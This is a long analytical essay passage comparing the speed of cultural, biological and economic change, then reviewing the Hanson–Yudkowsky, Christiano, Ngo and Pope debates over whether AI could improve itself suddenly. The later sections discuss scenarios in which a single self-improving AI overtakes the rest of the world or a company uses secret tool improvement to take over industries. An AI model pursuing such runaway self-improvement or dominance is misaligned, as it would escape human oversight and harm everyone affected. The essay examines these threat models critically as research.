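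Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching the top of the charts rose from about a dozen a year to about 40 over three decades. Listeners can replace albums three times as often while the kinds of sound on them stay much the same, so this faster turnover doesn't show that musical style changed faster.

Generation time explains most of the apparent conflict with Perreault. The animals in the 2020 study have generations of about a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault argues that we should ask how fast a moth or snail would evolve if it lived as long as a person. If change per generation stayed the same, the animal would evolve about 25 times more slowly, so pop music that keeps pace with finches would be changing about 25 times as fast as human bodies could.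 This crude estimate is not far from the factor of 35 in Perreault's own data. Leroi agrees that even the slowest artefacts change faster than human biology. He defends the comparison with short-lived animals by arguing that a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write and release.

The two studies also chose different things to measure. Leroi admits his team had no data on computers or mobile phones, and he expects computers would have turned out to evolve very fast compared with living things.

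### Is culture 100,000 times faster?

A far larger figure comes from an online argument about whether AI could improve as suddenly as humans did. It assumes that a learning brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while biological evolution makes one in the same time. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next through culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

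The multiplication is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumed fraction of one ten-thousandth, for which there is no evidence. If the fraction were one millionth, the ratio would be about 1,000. The estimate also treats a brain adjustment and a generation of natural selection as equal steps, though selection acts on thousands of individuals and many genes at once. And most of what children spend years learning, such as how to walk, talk and recognise faces, adds nothing to human knowledge.

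Perreault's data do not support a ratio anywhere near 100,000. At his per-generation rates, the body dimensions of a species that breeds every 20 years would change by less than 1% in a thousand years. A process 100,000 times as fast would change the length of an arrowhead by that much every four days and double it within a year.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the estimate covers all knowledge and arrowheads are a small part of it. Counting inventions would show a much larger gap than measuring pots, and there is no agreed unit for both a new gene and a new idea. The estimate does show why culture has so much room to be faster, since people learn an enormous amount in a lifetime and lose nearly all of it at death unless they pass it on. But I would give it no weight as a measurement of speed, and nobody has produced evidence for even a tenth of the figure.

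### When culture hardly changed

For most of the human past, culture changed slowly. Early humans made much the same kind of hand axe for more than a million years. More recently, people in northern Asia used the same type of small stone blade for more than 3,000 years, and Japanese smiths have made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

People with brains as large as ours lived in Africa and western Eurasia for perhaps 150,000 years while inventing very little, and researchers don't agree on why. The ability to learn from others was evidently not enough to make culture change quickly.

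Population size is one likely reason. A larger population has more inventors and is less likely to lose a skill by accident. If one person in 500 knows how to build a seagoing boat, a group of 500 loses the skill when that person dies before teaching anyone, while a group of 50,000 still has 99 other builders. Waring and Wood cite evidence from Oceania that larger populations had more complex technology. Better tools can also feed more people, who invent more tools, so cultural change can speed itself up.

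*Game-Changing Innovations* models cultures in which an invention changes the conditions for further invention. The model produces both gradual change and sudden bursts without any change in people's genes, so a burst of new tools in the archaeological record does not by itself show that people had become cleverer. Some apparent bursts may also be steady change that looks like a jump because archaeologists have finds from only a few dates. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* notes that the pace of cultural change is rarely constant and that researchers have seldom measured it directly.

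Institutions seem to be among the slow parts of culture. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) cites a study of the first states, those that arose without an existing state to copy. On average, they appeared about 3,400 years after people in the region came to rely mainly on farming, though this delay became shorter over time. The lactase variant, one of the fastest known genetic changes in humans, took only slightly longer to become common in Europe. Perreault doubts how far his results apply to institutions, social norms and political structures, which seriously limits the use of arrowheads as evidence about governments.

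### Culture taking over from genes

The lactase variant spread within the last 5,000 years, so human biology was still changing. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould believed, according to The Free Press, that it had stopped because people now adapted through culture. Culture can also cause genetic change, because a new custom alters which genes are useful. Those genetic changes may in turn make other customs possible. Researchers call this gene–culture coevolution, and *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* traces it deep into the Stone Age. Cooking, for example, probably allowed our digestive tracts to shrink. Some models suggest that human brains tripled in size because people with larger ones could store more of what others had learned.

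Waring and Wood think the partnership between genes and culture is ending. In their theory, genes first gave people the capacity for culture, then genes and culture shaped each other, and now people solve problems by cultural means before natural selection can act, a stage they call cultural preemption. They had already concluded in their 2021 review, *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, that culture was increasingly bypassing genetic evolution.

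Caesarean section is one of Waring and Wood's clearest examples of culture driving human evolution. Women whose babies could not pass through the birth canal used to die, often with the baby, and the operation now saves both. A daughter born this way is more likely to need a caesarean herself, so the operation lets the underlying genes persist and makes later generations more dependent on hospitals. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes the version of the theory that Waring and Wood published in *BioScience*. It quotes Wood as saying that "cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast", and gives eyeglasses as a milder example than caesareans.

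That claim is stronger than their evidence. They propose to measure the transition by comparing how much of the difference between people culture explains with how much genes explain, but they have not measured this over time. They rely on examples, and the best ones come from medicine, because doctors set out to defeat natural selection. They also concede in their preprint that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits. They estimate that humans have only recently entered the last stage of the transition and are a long way from completing it.

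The examples do show, more narrowly, that a fast process can remove the pressure on a slow one to change. Unlike the institution in the earlier model, genes adapt to a mismatch only when it causes people to die or have fewer children, so a custom that prevents this harm also stops the genes from adapting.

### Milk before the genes for it

Farmers in south-eastern Europe were processing milk 8,000 to 9,000 years ago, according to *Hunting for the LCT-13910*T Allele*. If the lactase variant started to become common only around 3000 BC, it lagged 3,000 to 4,000 years, or 120 to 160 generations, behind milk processing. The lag was somewhat shorter in central Europe, where farming arrived later. Throughout this time, almost no adults could digest lactose.

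People seem to have coped by fermenting milk, which breaks down much of the lactose and lets people without the variant eat it. Fermentation happens naturally when milk stands. *Determination of Milk Products in Ceramic Vessels of Corded Ware Culture*, a study of pots from a prehistoric burial, suggests on this basis that milk was already a food in Europe before most adults could drink it fresh.

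In Europe, genes for digesting milk in adulthood did eventually spread, probably because people who could drink fresh milk still had some advantage. Elsewhere, they often did not spread. Central Asian herders consume a lot of dairy, yet *Precision nutrition across climates* lists them among the peoples who lack lactase persistence. Dairy farming has since become an industry that supplies fresh milk to many more people who cannot digest it, though they can now buy lactase pills.

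## Has economic growth sped up in sudden steps?

Total economic output reflects much more of what people pass on than arrowheads and pop songs do, because it depends on how many people there are and how much each can produce. Economists have estimated world output as far back as two million years ago, and by their estimates it now grows about ten thousand times as fast as it did among early hunter-gatherers. They disagree about whether growth reached its present speed in a few jumps or accelerated continuously. If it jumped, decades of steady growth are little evidence about whether another jump is near.

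### Hunting, farming, industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) described world output as a sequence of phases, each with its own constant growth rate. Most of his 54 data points came from the economic historian Bradford DeLong, who derived them from population estimates. Output roughly followed population until the last two centuries or so, because most people lived near subsistence.

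| Phase | Output doubles every | Speed relative to the phase before | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2020 |

The last row looks odd, since the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His explanation is that the switch from farming to industry is still going on. He joined the phases with the formula

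output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is what the old phase would produce by itself and y is the same for the new one. If a is 1, the two simply add. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it drag on. The best fit gave 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming more than it displaced it.

These numbers let us calculate how long each switch takes, counting from when the growth rate has moved a tenth of the way from the old rate to the new one until it has moved nine-tenths of the way. By this measure, the switch to farming took about 2,400 years, or 1% of the time in which the hunters' economy doubled. The switch to industry takes about 430 years, nearly half of a farming-era doubling, and will not finish until about 2230. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that each switch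 took much less time than the old economy needed to double. That is clearly true of farming, but only loosely true of industry.

A transition between growth phases can be short compared with the old phase's doubling time because its length depends mainly on how fast the new phase grows. Suppose a sector that doubles every 900 years starts beside one that barely grows, and total output is the sum of the two. The new sector goes from a tenth of the economy to nine-tenths in about six doublings, or 5,800 years, and this figure is about the same whether the old sector doubles every 200,000 years or every million. The new sector has little effect on world totals while it is small, but someone looking in the right place could see it. Hanson notes that farming populations had been growing exponentially for several thousand years before they dominated world output.

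Hanson then estimated that if a fourth phase sped up growth by as much as earlier phases did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his worked example, output doubles every 2.3 weeks in the new phase, which first has a noticeable effect in 2041. Within six years, output grows by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040. Hanson thought the most likely cause would be machines that replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and improving a single small industry could not matter as much. He was describing faster growth across the whole economy, and doubted that one machine would improve itself and take over the world within a week.

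### More people, more ideas

The rival reading is that growth sped up smoothly, without distinct phases. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population over the previous 2,000 years followed a single curve, which would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates going back a million years to propose an explanation for why growth might have followed such a curve for so long.

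Any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one can plough with a given ox. If everyone has an equal small chance of thinking of something useful each year, a population twice as large has twice as many useful ideas. Before modern times, better methods mostly fed more people and did little to make each person richer. A larger population therefore produced better technology, which in turn supported a larger population.

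Let A be the level of technology and P the population. If ideas arrive in proportion to people, A grows at the rate gP, where g is a constant. Assume for simplicity that population rises in proportion to technology. Then P grows at the same rate, so

dP/dt = gP²

and the solution is P = 1/(g(T − t)), where T is a fixed date. Whenever the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. This is super-exponential growth, and the formula gives infinity at the date T.

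The feedback can also be weaker. In general, a quantity y grows at the rate s·yᴮ, where s is a constant and B measures how strongly size raises growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, y reaches infinity in a finite time, equal to 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 from population figures up to 1960.

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of this kind to world output since 10,000 BC. His version includes random shocks that affect later growth, so an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He estimated B at 0.55, which means each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In the fitted model, output almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

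Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, since that would break the laws of physics. He took the projection as a hint that the world economy is less stable than it has looked for two centuries. Output might still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something essential such as natural resources. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows that the infinity also depends on the exact form of the equation. Ronald Lee's 1988 model, on which Kremer built, has the same feedback between people and technology but ties growth to the logarithm of each, so growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity.

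Kremer's theory explains acceleration with few assumptions. Doubling land, labour and equipment should roughly double output, and better ideas should raise it further. Steady growth is harder to explain, because in Roodman's equations it essentially never happens unless some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the economy.

The theory can also be tested without fitting curves to world totals. If it is right, then among societies cut off from one another, those that began with more people should have developed technology faster. *Phase transitions and AGI* describes how Kremer checked this and found that the larger societies had advanced further. This supports the link between population and ideas, but it cannot show whether the world as a whole accelerated smoothly.

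### Did output ever double without warning?

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo applied the same test to all of history, using Wikipedia's series for world output, which comes mostly from DeLong. For each date, he found how long the latest doubling had taken, then checked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

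Before world output first doubled within a given length of time, it had almost always already doubled within a period four times as long. One exception is the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, which took 1,000 years, although output had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. A less certain exception is the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which took 6,000 years and coincided with the start of farming. At the growth rate just before that period, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, so an earlier doubling in under 24,000 years is unlikely. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, having failed to double in the previous 1,200, but this is not an exception because it had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year period. Some of the growth after 1300 was recovery, since world output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

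The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard, which fits the low value of *a* that Hanson found for it. The only sudden speedups come from the period with the fewest data points, some of them thousands of years apart, and a spell of fast or slow growth between two such points would not show up in the data.

### How good are the early numbers?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel criticizes the data behind these studies, tracing Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. DeLong used the same figures for this period, so Hanson's phases and the AI Impacts check also depend on that paragraph.

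Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological evidence, including population estimates based on radiocarbon dates. He concluded that the best-grounded data are at least weakly in tension with the idea that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He had no doubt that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thought a one-off change fitted the data at least as well. Overall, he concluded that we know very little about growth before modern times.

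Christiano replied that bad data also weaken the case for separate growth phases. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the estimated population of AD 1 is enough to change whether growth appears to have sped up over the next 1,500 years, and he accepted that the real error could be larger. Discarding those figures removes one piece of evidence for steady acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it. The most reliable data start around 1500, and in his view they show growth accelerating continuously, which fits a smooth curve much better than a sharp step.

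He also objected to comparing the models by how closely they fit the data. Hanson's phases missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best smooth curve of von Foerster's kind missed by 10%. But Hanson's model has many more adjustable numbers, and a model with more of them will nearly always fit better, whether or not it is true.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above 0 leads to a singularity. But he conceded that growth may have sped up in episodes, and that those episodes may all be behind us. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. A result with a 10% chance is weak evidence by itself, but I would not put much weight on any fit to these numbers, including Hanson's.

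### Growth stopped accelerating

The most recent data are the best, and neither model fits them well. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. World output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum that the figures offer little support for the idea that growth has been accelerating recently. His model predicts a long period of steady growth after a switch between phases, because each phase has a constant growth rate. However, his preferred fit puts the world in the middle of a switch. It implies that output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures it took 19 years to double.

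Roodman's curve is further off. Without its random shocks, and with B at 0.55, it reaches a singularity in 2047 only if the economy was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice its average rate over the previous two decades.

The most likely reason is that extra output stopped producing extra people. Families had fewer children as they grew richer, and worldwide fertility fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half by the late 2010s. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson points out that the most plausible models have diminishing returns, so each new idea takes more effort than the last. In such models, the number of researchers has to grow exponentially to keep growth steady. These models therefore give no reason to expect that growth would have risen since 1880, but they imply that it could accelerate again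 if extra output once more produced extra minds.

AI could have that effect if it replaced human researchers, since a richer economy can build more computers much faster than it can raise more children. Unlike Hanson's phases, the smooth-acceleration theory therefore includes a mechanism that shows what would have to change for growth to accelerate. But it doesn't fully explain the past, because income per person in the United States kept growing at much the same rate while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

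### Extrapolating from two transitions

Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks looks precise because three speed-ups in his preferred fit were of similar size. Only two of them are changes in output growth. The third compares the growth of the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years, when the largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years.

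The similarity also disappears in his other fit, in which the outputs of the phases add. That fit needs four phases, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The last two speed-ups are then only about fifteenfold and fourfold, and output in the next phase could double in anywhere from 0.05 to four years. The fit's average error was 1.8%, almost the same as the preferred fit's. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, this fit forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the preferred fit forecast 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

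Hanson considered his estimates of timing less reliable than his estimates of speed. He estimated when the present phase would end by assuming that the economy would double as many times in it as in an earlier phase. The answer ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on the fit and on which earlier phase he used. In a later version of the paper, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century.

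Economic growth accelerated greatly at least once, around the Industrial Revolution, and probably also when farming began. The farming acceleration was extremely short compared with the economy's previous doubling time, but the numbers for it are less reliable. The industrial acceleration is better documented and took centuries. A few generations of steady growth are therefore poor evidence that growth will stay steady, but we cannot tell from the historical record whether another acceleration is coming, when it would start, or whether output would then double in weeks or in years.

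## Does the rise of humans suggest that AI could improve suddenly?

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor roughly six million years ago. Since then, humans have built nuclear power stations and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees still forage in forests. Some AI researchers take this as evidence that a modest improvement in a mind can bring an enormous gain in power in a short time, and that AI could make a similar jump.

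Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, and Hanson saw no good reason to expect it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in a book.

### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013) set out his side in the most detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how much a mind gains when it uses its improved ability to improve itself again, and compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if the average is below one. In the first reactor, at the University of Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only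 because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that come out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. In this analogy, an AI that could improve by rewriting its software would improve much faster than one that had to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's evidence starts with fossils. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains in the same way throughout, and ability kept rising even though the brains changed only modestly. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than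 the first. Yudkowsky admits that improvements in thinking are hard to quantify, so he doesn't rely on these dates alone.

He also argues from the brain's energy use. A human brain consumes about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might allow it to do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would then favour a smaller brain that saved the difference. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy. He would also have expected chimpanzees to catch up if progress had become steeply harder for the species that was ahead, but they never did.

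A critic could reply that selection on brains became stronger as people competed more with their wits, and that steady progress depended on this increase. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably became stronger, but he thinks this leaves little room for falling returns. A mutation with a tenth of the advantage is a tenth as likely to survive and spreads ten times more slowly, so if returns had fallen steeply, brains would almost have stopped evolving. This is a good argument about reproductive advantage, which can differ from the gain in ability. If people preferred slightly cleverer mates, a tiny gain in ability could bring many more children, and Yudkowsky concedes that his evidence is weaker to the extent that this happened.

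Human intelligence might also have been a fluke that we observe only because it produced us. Yudkowsky answers by imagining lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, some of which normally take ten hours and others a hundred. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones. By the same reasoning, wildly improbable steps in evolution should be spread over the billions of years of life on Earth, and the few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are too short to contain one.

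Yudkowsky argues that engineers should do better than natural selection. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only a handful of times, because there are few useful stages on the way to one, but an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work towards it. If engineers needed 80 years to build an AI like *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. But AI has not developed in that order. As he pointed out in 2021, AI systems could write code before they had a chimpanzee's depth of understanding, so there may never be a *Homo erectus* stage from which to count those years.

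The last premise is that AI could reinvest its gains in improving its own mind. Farming, science and computers gave people more resources and knowledge, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers. Frequent reinvestment also matters more than a large return each time. A return of 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a single hundredfold return over the same period.

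A simple formula shows how much depends on the size of the returns. Let I be ability, E the total effort that has gone into improving it, and

I = aEᵇ

where a and b are constants. Natural selection supplies effort at a steady rate, so if b is 1, ability rises in a straight line. In a self-improving AI, ability determines how fast effort accumulates, so dE/dt = I. If b is 1, ability then grows exponentially. If b is 2, it reaches infinity in finite time. If b is ½, it still rises only in a straight line, and there is no explosion.

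Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing that b is 1 or somewhat more. Even if he is right, b could be exactly 1, which gives a constant doubling time of (ln 2)/a, and we can't estimate a for software from fossils. He himself thought that an AI might need anything from seconds to years of self-improvement to become superintelligent.

In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI that is well into an intelligence explosion learns to predict how proteins fold and soon afterwards designs molecular machines that build much faster computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and it could do nothing else. Its success showed that people could reach this milestone without an intelligence explosion, though a narrow program doesn't test what a general one could do with the same skill.

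### Hanson's reply: people gained power by sharing

Hanson thinks that human power comes mostly from what people learn from one another. In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 message to a mailing list, he pointed out that sharing ideas within one's own head is far easier than sharing them with other people. Yet one person invents so little that most innovation still comes from ideas that people share. An AI that was modestly better at sharing ideas internally would therefore be one more contributor to a large system, and it would need an enormous advantage to outdo everyone else by itself.

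In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company that secretly improves the tools it uses to improve its tools, until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers in this way. In 1968 his team demonstrated the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made his team radically productive. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought human brains took over and Engelbart didn't because they differed in how quickly their output became an input to their next improvement.

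Yudkowsky and Hanson both accept that the size of a leader's advantage depends on how easily others can copy it. Our ancestors moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genes could not spread to chimpanzees. By contrast, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year when Yudkowsky wrote, compared with 3% in Australia, because China could cheaply adopt what others had already invented. Hanson observes that farming and industry created less extreme winners than earlier transitions, and thinks the main reason is that information had become easier to copy.

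An AI's improvements could be hard for others to use, like genes, or easy to share, like published science. If each system has a peculiar design and its developers keep their methods secret, its improvements will be useless to its rivals. If systems are similar, developers can sell improvements to one another, and the whole field will advance together. Yudkowsky adds that a small lead can still be decisive if progress is fast enough, since a rival seven days behind may be a whole technology behind.

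He also doubts that large numbers of people work together as well as Hanson's argument requires. In 1999, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote with advice from several strong players. The team played much better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. This was one game and most of the voters were weak players, so it shows only that adding people can be an inefficient way to add ability.

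Hanson's reply is better evidence about who would gain from AI improvements than about how fast they would come. Improvements that spread to everyone could speed up the whole field, and Hanson has predicted an economy that doubles within weeks. If he is right that improvements would be shared, one AI is unlikely to get far ahead of all the others, but AI as a whole might still outpace people.

### Did our ancestors cross a threshold?

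Some anthropologists go further than Hanson. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans are exceptional mainly because they are good at learning from others, and much less because they reason well individually. Even in the simplest foraging societies, people depend on tools and local knowledge that nobody could work out alone, and they often don't know why their methods work. If this is right, a small genetic change could have had huge effects by allowing knowledge to accumulate.

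Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that comparing the rise of humans to AI development is misleading. Humans have a symbolic language in which they can record and develop complex ideas, and chimpanzees don't. A species can gain such a language only once, so if most of the human advantage came from that step, further improvements in brains or software might not bring a similar gain. AI systems that learn from human writing already benefit from language.

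Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in his 2013 report. He grants that our ancestors probably crossed thresholds, but doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed all of them. People pass on knowledge slowly and badly. If they could copy a complete skill from one mind to another, or make a thousand copies of Einstein, they might find that they had been only 1% of the way past the threshold. He acknowledges that the first 1% may have been worth more than the other 99%, but asks why, in that case, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did.

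Historical growth can't settle this, as he acknowledges. But AI has already passed one of his proposed thresholds, because a developer can train a system once and run as many exact copies as its computers allow. So far this has not caused an explosion, but copies of a system that can't do original research can't do the work of a research team, so copying might matter much more once systems improve.

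### Christiano's reply: nobody was selecting for technology

Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds explains the human jump differently. Chimpanzees are good at leaving descendants but very bad at building technology, because natural selection favoured only the first. An individual ape that passes on knowledge slightly better gets little benefit, even if the habit would transform its species after a thousand generations. Something can improve steadily on the measure it is selected for and still change very suddenly on another.

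AI developers do select for usefulness. If a general ability to learn and reason makes a system more useful, they will try to include it as early as possible, even if it is weak and expensive at first. The first AI with that ability should therefore be much less capable than a person, and it should then improve in steps that people can observe and sell. On this view, AI need not repeat the sudden jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans.

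Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021. Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because it explains why AI might differ from evolution without showing that it will. He thought the human case showed something about minds in general, whatever selection was favouring. He argued that because a small addition to a brain that had evolved for finding food and outwitting other apes was enough for nuclear physics, some small design changes must open up very many abilities at once. He agreed that the first general AI might well be weaker than a human, but he didn't think it would stay weak for years once its developers gave it a hundred times as much computing power.

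Yudkowsky also asked for examples of a technology with 95% of the ingredients and 10% of the effect. Bitcoin had no predecessor a year earlier with nine-tenths of its design and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replied that such surprises happen where few people have invested much, as when one large laboratory takes over a problem that lone programmers had been working on. He expected trillions of dollars to be going into AI before it became dangerous, leaving few easy gains to find. Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from neglected parts of a field that spends heavily elsewhere.

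### Ngo's counter

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in 2020 that Christiano's reply depends on two claims. He gave a 50% chance to the first, that apes would have developed culture much more gradually if selection had favoured it all along, and a 30% chance to the second, that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more useful. A reader pointed out that, if the claims are independent, there is only a 15% chance that both are true, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden jump. Ngo replied that these are narrow questions about one argument, and that the more finely he divided the problem, the less he trusted the way he was dividing it.

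His doubts about the first claim come from the way knowledge accumulates. Suppose people copy a skill correctly with probability p each time. On average, the first failure comes at copy number

1/(1 − p)

which is the tenth copy if p is 90%, the twentieth if it is 95%, and the hundredth if it is 99%. Steady improvements in copying would therefore produce a sudden lengthening of traditions, even under selection for culture. But some skills are much easier to copy than others. As copying improved, apes might have acquired simple traditions first and harder ones later, and the total would have risen more smoothly than the formula suggests.

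Ngo thought it about equally likely that the obstacle was social, which would support Christiano's view. The first ape to use a word gains nothing if no other ape understands it, and listeners have to worry about being deceived. Deliberate breeding could overcome such problems. Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect gradual improvement, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a jump. Nobody can run this experiment, and it is hard to see what else would settle the question.

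On the second claim, Ngo notes that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. A neglected idea could have a larger effect the later somebody finds it, because more computing power will be available to apply it. Developers also can't train directly for everything they want, so they train systems on what they can measure, such as predicting the next word of a text, and hope that wider abilities will follow.

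A critic answered that Christiano's argument requires only that developers keep choosing the more useful system, not that they be clever. That seems right about which systems they release, but training is closer to Ngo's description, since some abilities of language models appeared as by-products of learning to predict text. Developers do test for such abilities, though, whereas natural selection didn't favor apes for their ability at physics. A large surprise could still occur between tests, but a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people would have to arise within a single round of development.

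### Pope's objection: training is not like evolution

In 2023, another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, objected that AI training lacks the feature of evolution that produced the human jump. Evolution has an outer loop, in which natural selection changes genes once a generation, and an inner loop, in which each animal's brain learns throughout its life. The inner loop is vastly faster, which is the basis for the estimate that culture is 100,000 times as fast as evolution. For most of history, what an animal learned was lost when it died, so the inner loop had nothing to build on. Progress sped up enormously once culture let people keep some of what they learned.

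AI developers did not start from that position. Training directly adjusts the connections that store what a system has learned, and developers keep the result. They also use much of their computing power for a few large training runs, whereas evolution tests huge numbers of slightly different designs. If Pope is right, AI already has the gain that culture gave people, so developers cannot get it again.

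AI systems still lose much of what they learn. A model that works out a new method during a task usually keeps nothing of it in its weights afterwards, unless someone uses the record to train a later model. A good way to keep and pool such lessons might therefore be one cause of a sudden improvement in AI.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gave a different answer in 2025. He thinks a closer comparison than evolution is what people did after their brains had largely stopped changing, when they invented mathematics, science and industry with nobody to teach them. Language models learned mostly by imitating human writing, so a system that could make open-ended discoveries for itself might still advance abruptly.

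Pope's objection is a strong argument against the idea that ordinary training must at some point repeat the human jump. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's claim about reinvestment, which concerns AI systems that do AI research and doesn't depend on an outer loop.

### Evolutionary time and cultural time

The rise of humans was sudden by the standards of evolution. The 10,000 years since farming began are about one six-hundredth of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But nobody who lived through it would have noticed a jump, because the switch to farming alone took more than two thousand years. The change was gradual on the timescale of culture, and AI developers also work on that timescale, copying and improving one another's systems from month to month.

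Christiano had written that before AI becomes great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that people took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI. Because 10,000 years is very short on an evolutionary timescale, he put the equivalent gap for AI at a month, or possibly an hour.

He did not explain the conversion, but one six-hundredth of fifty years of AI research is a month. Other conversions are just as reasonable. Ten thousand years spans 400 human generations, and if developers produce a new generation of models every six months, 400 generations would take 200 years. Human evolution gives no reason to prefer either answer, so we cannot use it to predict how long an AI takeoff would last in calendar time.

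Christiano instead compared rates directly. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, just as culture must have overtaken evolution when it was about as fast as evolution. If AI contributes a tenth as much to AI research as people do, and its contribution keeps doubling while theirs stays the same, it will match theirs after 3.3 doublings. That takes more than three years if its contribution doubles every year, and 23 days if it doubles every week. The amount of warning depends on how fast AI's contribution is growing just before it matches people's.

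Yudkowsky asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence was as fast as evolution. Nobody knows, but this doesn't refute Christiano, since one process can overtake another even if nobody can date when it happened. The long stagnation of early culture suggests that human intelligence overtook evolution slowly.

The human case does show a slow process producing a faster one that was no longer limited by its pace. In *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the 2008 debate, a sceptic who has seen only natural selection supposes that brains might work 50% faster. The other speaker expects them to be about a thousand times faster and to design complex machines within centuries. If AI research by machines were a thousand times as fast as research by people, it would make a year's progress in about nine hours. At the ratio of 35 that Perreault's data on arrowheads and animals suggest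 for culture and human biology, it would take about ten days. Neither ratio need apply to AI, but they show how gradual change in a fast process can be sudden on the timescale of a slower one.

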